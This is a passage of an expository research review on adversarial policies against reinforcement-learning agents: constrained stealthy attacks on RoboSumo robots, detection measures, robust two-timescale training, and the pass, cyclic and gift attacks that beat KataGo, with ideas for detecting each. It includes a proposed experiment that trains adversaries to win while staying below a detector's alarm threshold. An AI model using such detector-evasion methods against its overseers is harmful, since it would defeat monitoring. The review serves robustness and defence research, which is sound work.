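The visibility of an attack with ε = 0.2 depends mostly on the game. Suppose a blocker never falls in normal play and cannot get up once it has fallen. An attacker that makes it fall at the first opportunity needs control for only one step, and usually gets it within the first few steps. The blocker then spends 95% of the discounted game on the ground. The state shift is 1.90, which equals the sharper bound, and any density model would detect it.

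In the earlier example, the runner gives away its side by leaning, and the ideal test catches an attacker with full control after about ten attempts. With a budget of 0.2, the blocker picks the correct side 60% of the time instead of 50%. The frequencies of the four combinations of sides move from 25% each to 30% or 20%, a total shift of 0.2. Each attempt gives only 0.02 nats of evidence, so the ideal test needs about 343 attempts. By then the blocker has won about 34 more times than an ordinary one, compared with 5 for the attacker with full control.

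Real robots are probably somewhere between these cases. The normal policy acts on four steps out of five and tends to correct whatever the attacker has just done, so the attacker will struggle to keep the robot in a contorted pose. But the attacker can still tip the robot into a fall that the normal policy can't recover from.

### Sumo robots at equal win rates

Liu and colleagues tested their attack in RoboSumo, wrestling contests between multi-legged robots, using pairs of ants, bugs and spiders. The victim observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. They trained each attacker with PPO for 20 million steps.

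The main comparison is between two attackers with the same success rate, one constrained with ε = 0.2 and one with full control. Plots of the numbers that vary most in the victim's observation show that their distributions stayed much closer to those in normal play under the constrained attack.

They also measured the *Wasserstein-2 distance* between the state distributions with and without an attack. This measure is based on the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It was clearly smaller for the constrained attacks, with budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, than for full control. KL divergence and the Hellinger distance gave the same ranking.

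The win rates were equal in the first comparison but probably not in the second. In an appendix, the attacker's score against victims without a defence fell with its budget, from 0.90 with full control to 0.78 with a budget of 0.7 and 0.59 with 0.3. If ties count as half a win, as in the paper's scores for victims, two evenly matched wrestlers would each score 0.5, so the attacker with a budget of 0.3 may have gained little over an ordinary opponent. These scores also suggest that the full-control attacker in the main comparison was not particularly strong, since it won no more often than an attacker with ε = 0.2.

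Liu and colleagues measured distances between distributions and published animations in which smaller budgets look more normal, but they did not run a novelty detector on any of these attacks. Neither the distances nor the animations can be converted into a detection rate. Suppose one number in the observation normally has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the attack shifts it by 0.1. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is only 0.01, but a detector could recognise the attack almost perfectly from one reading. If another number has a standard deviation of 10 and shifts by 1, the squared distance is 100 times larger, yet one reading gives an AUC of 0.53. The KL divergence would be more useful because it limits how well any detector can perform, but the paper reports it on an unexplained scale and only for single states, so it leaves out evidence from the order of the states.

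The choice of features may also make the attack look closer to normal play than it is. Liu and colleagues discarded low-variance features as unimportant to simplify the plots. But a feature that hardly changes in normal play can be the most useful one for a detector, because even a small deviation stands out. The Mahalanobis distance gives such deviations more weight.

The paper's appendix lists the ten or so most variable features under each attack, which allows a rough check. For spiders, six of the ten features listed for normal play also appear in the list for each attack, constrained and unconstrained. For ants, the count is nine for both attacks. The constrained attack preserved more of the features only for bugs, eight against five. The lists don't show how far each distribution moved, so they don't contradict the distance measurements, but they suggest that the size of the effect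 varies between robots.

Liu and colleagues argue that a defender often cannot compare actions because an agent's actions may be private. That is true of many systems, but a sumo-wrestling agent observes its opponent's joints and could learn to predict how they move.

### Training the victim against a faster attacker

A defender can also make stealthy attacks less harmful without detecting them. Liu and colleagues define a victim's exploitability at budget ε as

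Expl(π) = −min_φ V(π, μ_ε)

and look for the victim policy with the lowest value. The obvious approach is to let victim and attacker train against each other at the same speed, but this can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player keeps switching to the best reply to the other's last choice, they cycle through all three actions forever. Liu and colleagues tried four such methods in this game, two with best replies and two with small gradient steps at equal rates, and all of them left the victim exploitable.

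In the method that worked, the attacker adapts fully before each small step by the victim. The victim therefore always trains against its current worst case and gains nothing by specialising against an outdated attacker. Computing a full best response at every step takes a lot of computation, so in a second version, called *two-timescale* training, both players take gradient steps but the attacker has a much higher learning rate. To come within δ of the lowest possible exploitability, the theorem sets the attacker's rate in proportion to δ⁴ and the victim's to δ⁸. For δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the attacker's rate is 10,000 times the victim's.

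In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich had already proved a result of this kind for games in which both players have full control and every step has some chance of ending the game. Liu and colleagues drop the second condition by using discounted rewards. They extend the result to partial control by building the normal policy's share of the actions into the game's rewards and transitions, so that the attacker has full control in the modified game.

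The number of training steps is polynomial in 1/δ and the size of the game, under several assumptions. States and actions must be finite, and each policy must be a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. The *mismatch coefficient* must also be finite. It divides how often a state occurs, when one player gives a best response to the other, by how often games start in that state. If a game always starts from the same position, this ratio is infinite for every other reachable state, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover sumo robots with neural networks and continuous movements.

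The guarantee also applies to the average exploitability over training, so the final policy could be worse. The method therefore outputs a policy picked at random from the training history. According to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026), many other efficient methods have guarantees only for averages or mixtures of past policies. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that the last policy converges in expectation for games that satisfy an extra curvature condition.

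The first experiments used Kuhn poker, a card game small enough that a computer can find the exact best response. Training against that response reduced exploitability fastest and most steadily. Two-timescale training came close if the attacker's rate was high enough, and did better than training at equal rates.

In RoboSumo, Liu and colleagues trained victims for 30 million steps, froze them and trained new attackers against them. Victims from two-timescale training were harder to beat than those from equal-rate training, self-play or *fictitious play*, in which each player trains against a mixture of the other's past policies. The next table gives the new attackers' scores when the attacker's budget differed from the one the defender had prepared for.

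| Victim trained for | Attacker's budget 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Budget 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget should prepare for a large one, because underestimating it raises the strongest attacker's score from 0.50 to 0.71, while overestimating it raises the weakest attacker's score only from 0.38 to 0.44. The table also suggests that the retrained victims still wrestle well against ordinary opponents, which victims retrained by earlier methods had trouble doing. An attacker can always choose to play normally, so if its training worked, an ordinary opponent should score no higher than the attacker did.

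### Other opponents held near normal behaviour

A budget on the probability of control still allows the attacker to do things that never happen in normal play. A limit on the KL divergence from normal behaviour does not. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses such a limit to train a hostile car in simulated traffic. The ideal attacker chooses each possible path y with probability

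P*(y) ∝ P_normal(y) · exp( −J(y) / τ )

where J(y) is the victim's total reward if the car follows path y, and τ sets how strongly the attacker must keep to normal driving. A path that normal drivers never take keeps a probability of zero.

Suppose that drivers cut in sharply 5% of the time, that the victim earns 0 when this happens and 1 otherwise, and that τ = 0.5. The attacker then cuts in 28% of the time. Each encounter produces 0.28 nats of evidence, so the ideal test needs about 24 encounters, but the victim may crash in the first.

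In the experiments, a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning collided in 16.8% of scenarios when the other traffic followed recorded human driving, and in 40.7% when the attacker controlled a car. The attacker's paths were physically plausible but less likely under the model of normal driving than paths drawn from that model. A detector based on this likelihood might therefore catch some of them, but the study reports no detection rates.

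*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires adversaries to play rationally, which means their behaviour must be a good reply to some possible partner. In a cooperative task, a team policy that earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself earned only 4.6 with such an adversary. The team policy had learned to pass its partner clockwise, and when it met the adversary, each waited for the other to give way. An opponent can therefore do severe damage without acting erratically or deliberately sabotaging itself. A detector that had only seen partners pass clockwise would probably still flag this adversary, because its behaviour is unfamiliar even though it is rational.

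The sumo results, the traffic attack and the earlier blocker that won 84% of games by moving into the runner's path make it plausible that an opponent can win while looking fairly normal. None of these studies ran a detector, so they don't show whether such an opponent could avoid setting one off.

### A direct test

Two studies of other systems show how to measure the trade-off between what an adversary achieves and how easily it is detected. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (2025) trains a game player who cheats by using hidden information, such as where enemies are. Training with a range of detection penalties gives a curve of reward against detectability, and the cheater plays more cautiously as the penalty rises. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026), the attacker corrupts a robot's predictions of future images while trying to keep a detector's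 score low. With a large enough penalty, the detector's AUC fell below 0.5, but by then the attacker had stopped corrupting the predictions. Reporting the AUC without the harm would have made the attack look successful.

The same experiment is possible with the runner and the blocker. The defender would first train several ordinary blockers with different styles, then fit the detectors on games against some of them and measure false alarms in games against the others. The detectors should include a density model of the runner's activations, a model that predicts the runner's next state without the blocker's action as input, a model that predicts the blocker's actions, and a test that adds up evidence over the whole game. The defender should set each detector's threshold so that it raises an alarm in about 1% of ordinary games.

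New blockers would then train against the frozen runner and one frozen detector, with a reward for winning and a penalty based on the detector's score. They should also observe the detector's running total, so that they can learn to stop behaving abnormally before the total reaches the threshold. Six penalty levels, five random starts and four detectors would require 120 training runs. If each run took eight hours, as in the original attack, all 120 would take 40 days on one four-core machine, or two days on twenty.

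The main result should be the share of games that the blocker wins before any alarm. An ordinary blocker already wins 47% of its games with almost no alarms, so an adversary has to do better than that. Telling 52% from 47% reliably takes about 1,600 games with each blocker. Testing the adversary against a second runner would then show whether it exploits this victim or has become a better blocker in general.

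An adversary that won 60% of its games and set off the alarm in 1% of them would show that this runner can be beaten by play that rarely triggers this detector. If no adversary managed this, the result would be harder to interpret, because PPO might have failed to find a strategy that exists. The defender should refit the detector on games against the successful adversaries and repeat the test.

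## Attacks on Go engines

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked did not play at a human level, so better players might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, a freely available Go engine that plays far better than any human, and they beat it too. Go can also be used to test how much it helps an engine to be familiar with a kind of position. KataGo's developer later added the attack to the engine's training data, which made a rare kind of position familiar, and researchers then attacked the engine again.

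### Groups, capture and passing

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

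A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before scoring. Engines usually play under rules that score the board mechanically. Each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty intersection in a region that touches only their stones, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Under these rules, a hopeless stone generally stays on the board unless the other player captures it, and the empty region around it counts for neither player.

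### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in the board and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible move a probability, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. People often call these the policy network and the value network, although in KataGo they share most of their layers.

KataGo then searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and each addition is a *visit*. When it is KataGo's turn in a position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

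V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, p(c) is the policy's probability for c, N counts the positions examined from a given point onward, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that looks best for the opponent in the same way. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move that the search examined most.

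Suppose that α = 1 and N(x) = 101. A move with a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.6 and 60 visits scores 0.68. A move with a probability of 0.3, an average value of 0.5 and 9 visits scores 0.80, so the search tries that one next. An unexamined move with a probability of 0.001 gets an exploration bonus of only 0.01, so the search may not examine it for a long time. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes by looking ahead, but it relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to.

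KataGo learns from self-play. Its policy output learns to imitate the search result, and its value output learns to predict the winner. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, released in June 2022, had trained for the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics card. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 search visits per move, better than any human.

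### Training against a frozen engine

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary on games against it. Like KataGo, the adversary has a network and a search, but its search must predict the replies of a different player, the victim. On the adversary's turns, the search uses much the same formula as KataGo's. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and draws a reply from the policy output.

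The attacker therefore needs more access than in the robot games, because it must be able to run the victim's network on positions of its choice, though it doesn't need the weights. The predictions also underestimate the victim's skill because they leave out its search. Simulating that search would make the predictions nearly exact but multiply the computation needed for the adversary's search by the victim's number of visits.

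The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and starts from random weights. A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo, so training begins against an early, weak version. When the adversary wins more than half of its games, it faces a stronger version, and later stages also give the victim more search. The adversary uses 600 visits per move in most tests.

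### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's June 2022 network playing without search. Its training took about 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered across the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary's corner counts, and its scattered stones cancel much of KataGo's territory.

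A human might also pass there, expecting the scattered stones to be removed before scoring. But Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and KataGo had trained on the mechanical rules. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

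Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged these games because the games look very different from self-play. The adversary's own small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so predicting them was not too hard for a neural network.

The attack works only against a victim that hardly searches. Even when the adversary simulated the victim's search, it won only 8% of games against the same network with 16 visits. Wang and colleagues also patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The patched engine won all 1,000 test games against this adversary. However, passing is the only good move in some Go positions, and another adversary learned to exploit the patched engine's inability to pass in them.

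### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched engine, it found the *cyclic attack*, which lures the engine into losing a large group that forms a ring. An expert on the team analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White. Its moves were poor from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones formed a ring around this group. From move 74 the adversary surrounded the ring from outside over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

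The table gives the adversary's results against the June 2022 network without the patch.

| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Deeper search is still not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The patched engine did about as badly at 4,096 visits, losing 95.7% of 1,052 games. This attack used much more computation than the pass attack, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

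The adversary is a bad Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. Anyone could play it on the Go server KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked roughly as a beginner. The comparison is slightly unfair, since its search modeled people as if they played like KataGo. But like the robot blocker that beat the normal runner and lost to the masked one, the adversary exploits one kind of opponent.

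Without further training, the adversary also won some games against other engines, beating the final version of Leela Zero (released in February 2021) in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo (2019) in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such engines. After studying the adversary's games, Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, had by 2023 won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then on KGS, with no computer help. He had also beaten it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the method against several more engines.

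### An evaluation that changes too late

For most of a lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring, when KataGo can no longer save the game. In 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, its last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games lost with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. An alarm triggered by a drop in KataGo's own estimate would therefore typically come at least five moves too late.

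A detector that flags low confidence would do no better, since KataGo should estimate a 99% chance of winning against a beginner. In some games the estimate swings up and down before it settles, and a detector could detect those swings. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the swings begin while the ring can still escape capture.

Disagreement between several networks might be a better signal. The adversary's value output is less confident than KataGo's during these games and changes more slowly, so it could be useful to compare KataGo's output with that of a network trained on such games. An ensemble of ordinary engines might not help, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share the weakness and could make the same error.

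If an alarm did come in time, the engine could respond by searching more. Pelrine and colleagues tried this on ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But these positions came from games against an earlier, weaker adversary. In five positions from games that the engine had lost with a million visits per move, it did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

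Nobody is sure why the network misjudges rings. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would travel around the loop and the network would count the same liberties several times, so it would overestimate the group's safety.

### Is a ring unfamiliar?

Rings can arise in normal play but are very uncommon, according to Wang and colleagues, so unfamiliarity is a natural explanation in the case of the 2022 network. But strange play was not enough to beat the patched engine, just as the limp robot blocker was odd but mostly harmless. The team also tested the engine against opponents that played random moves, random moves near the edge, moves in a spiral, or mirror images of the engine's own moves. Such games must also be rare in self-play, yet the patched June 2022 network won nearly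 all of them.

Whether a detector would flag a ring as unusual depends on what it measures. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so almost every position after the opening is new, and a detector that flagged every unseen position would raise an alarm in every game. The detector therefore has to measure how similar a position is to those already seen. If it compares small patches of the board, it may miss a ring, because a ring can consist of ordinary local shapes.

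Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by only one or two stones, so that a ring of stones is complete in one and broken in the other. The score, the safety of the groups and the best next move are practically the same in both, but many KataGo networks evaluate the two positions very differently. By most simple measures of distance between whole boards, the two would be almost identical, so a detector that used such a measure would give them nearly the same novelty score.

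The victim's activations are more promising. Wang and colleagues compared them across these pairs and found two or three channels in the network's 26th layer that changed over the whole board when the ring was broken. (A channel holds one number for each point of the board.) The channels did not change this way when a stone was swapped in a position whose ring was already broken. A defender might be able to turn these channels into a ring detector, but the evidence comes from only three pairs and one control. The channels also responded, though more weakly, to a ring that was in no danger, so they would probably flag safe rings too.

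### KataGo trains on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The May 2024 network had trained on about 1.26 billion more positions than the last network before the change. If games started this way yield as much data as other games, even a 0.08% share would be about a million positions.

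The training worked against the original adversary, which won about 6% of games against a May 2023 network playing without search and none of 50 games when that network used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it started winning again, still by capturing rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with two later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

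| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Retrained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Retrained further | 65,536 | 27% |
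| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Newly retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Newly retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries in the table were trained differently, so the results do not show that KataGo got worse. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was stronger than its predecessor and also did better against the December 2023 network (35% versus 27% at 65,536 visits).

The table shows how narrowly each fix worked. In February 2024 the developer added training positions from the attack on the December network. At 4,096 visits, that adversary won 65% of games against the December network but only 3% against the May network. The next adversary won 75% with a larger, more oblong ring. Retraining it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the victim, or about 9% counting all the training of the adversaries it came from.

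No network in these tests is newer than May 2024. KataGo began to release larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them, so the win rates may not hold for the KataGo of late 2026. People still use the program. For example, *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, has the agents play Go against version 1.18.2.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Rings were still a small part of KataGo's training, so Tseng and colleagues trained a network against them much more heavily. They started with the June 2022 network and its adversary and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim.

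Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training with. Its training set kept data from earlier rounds, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries too. The final victim, from January 2024, still lost often to new adversaries. The ninth adversary, which trained against it, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had not trained against the intermediate victims, using less than 5% of the victim's training computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% when the victim's search was increased to 4,096 visits.

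All of these adversaries captured rings of stones, which differed in size, position and especially the group they enclosed. That group was very large in the second round and a small diamond in the ninth. These differences hardly matter to a person. An amateur can beat these attacks by capturing the enclosed group before the adversary captures the ring or, against the separate adversary, by not filling the ring's last liberty.

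This is the best evidence that familiarity is not enough. The network played almost a fifth of its recent games against opponents that built rings, so rings cannot have been rare for it. It had learned to handle the rings it met, but not slightly different ones.

Some doubt remains because Tseng and colleagues did not measure how unusual the new rings were. A change that looks trivial to a person may be large in the network's activations, and a density model might detect it. Some attacks were also repetitive. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network made almost the same shape inside the ring every time, so a detector that compared many games could have caught it even if each game looked normal on its own.

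Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries that find these attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victims.

### The gift attack and a different kind of network

One of their adversaries uses the *gift attack*, which exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life and KataGo's position collapses. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply beyond about 1,000 visits.

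A person would not offer the two stones. KataGo's mistake is odd because its network has an input that marks the moves forbidden by the repetition rule. After KataGo's developer added examples to the training data, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether rings are a problem only for convolutional networks, the type that KataGo uses. These networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A *vision transformer* can relate distant points directly, so it might recognise a ring as a whole. They trained a vision transformer engine by self-play, finishing in January 2024. They estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

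This engine had the same weakness. The original adversary had never met it, yet won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The engine also misjudged a ring that the team built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%.

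Because convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an engine faces only opponents that play the way it does. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players and had them play the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against a convolutional network and 24% against a network that combined convolution with transformer blocks. Neither network had trained by self-play, so self-play cannot be the whole explanation, although rings are presumably rare in human games too.

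The drop from 70% to 24% is encouraging, but it is not yet evidence that the engine is robust, because the adversary was not trained against the new network. KataGo's 2023 networks also did well until an adversary was trained against them.

### What a detector could look for

Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and Ju and colleagues do not report testing a novelty detector, an activation probe for rings or an uncertainty measure on these games. Any conclusion about detectors is therefore an inference from how the engines failed.

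A detector of unfamiliar positions could pass a position that resembles the training data but that the engine still misjudges. KataGo's training data has contained rings since December 2022, so a detector fitted to that data would probably treat them as fairly normal, whether or not the engine can play them. Retraining could make this worse, because the engine learns something about the rings in each new batch, but the detector may learn to accept rings in general. A defender could avoid this by fitting the detector only to games from before December 2022, or only to positions that the engine judged correctly.

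A detector could also use the opponent's moves. The adversaries play badly, and one of them passes for its first few turns. KataGo's network is already trained to predict the opponent's next move as a side task, so a defender could easily score an opponent's actions the way Kazari and colleagues scored those of teammates. Such a detector would probably flag these adversaries long before the ring closed, but it would probably flag every beginner too. An adaptive attacker could also play more naturally. Pelrine has copied several of the later attacks by hand, including the one with the repetitive inner shape. That one took more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and in the game that succeeded, the final threat to the ring was also a sensible move for another reason.

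A purpose-built check looks more promising, because people spot rings easily. A short program could look for a group that loops around enemy stones, count its liberties exactly and compare them with those of the enclosed group. This check would not depend on how often rings had appeared in training. KataGo already receives hand-coded information about liberties and about *ladders*, which are chases that zigzag across the board. Engines also misjudge ladders.

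The check could also be learned. Ju and colleagues froze their two networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether a ladder would succeed. The predictions were right 80% of the time on the combined network and 59% on the convolutional one. The same method could be tried on rings, with each ring labeled by whether it can still escape.

If the check raised an alarm, masking the opponent's stones would be useless, since an engine that ignores them cannot play Go. But the engine could consider capturing the enclosed group, as a person would.

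A check for rings would need to define them carefully, because KataGo also seems to misjudge near-rings with one stone missing. The adversary that won 81% of its games built rings from loosely linked stones, and the victim made the last solid connection itself, one move before losing the ring. A check that required solid connections would detect that ring too late to save it, while a looser check would raise more false alarms in ordinary games.

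A check for rings would detect only attacks that use rings, so it would have missed the gift attack. The patch against early passing was similarly narrow, since it completely stopped the first adversary but the next one found the cyclic attack.
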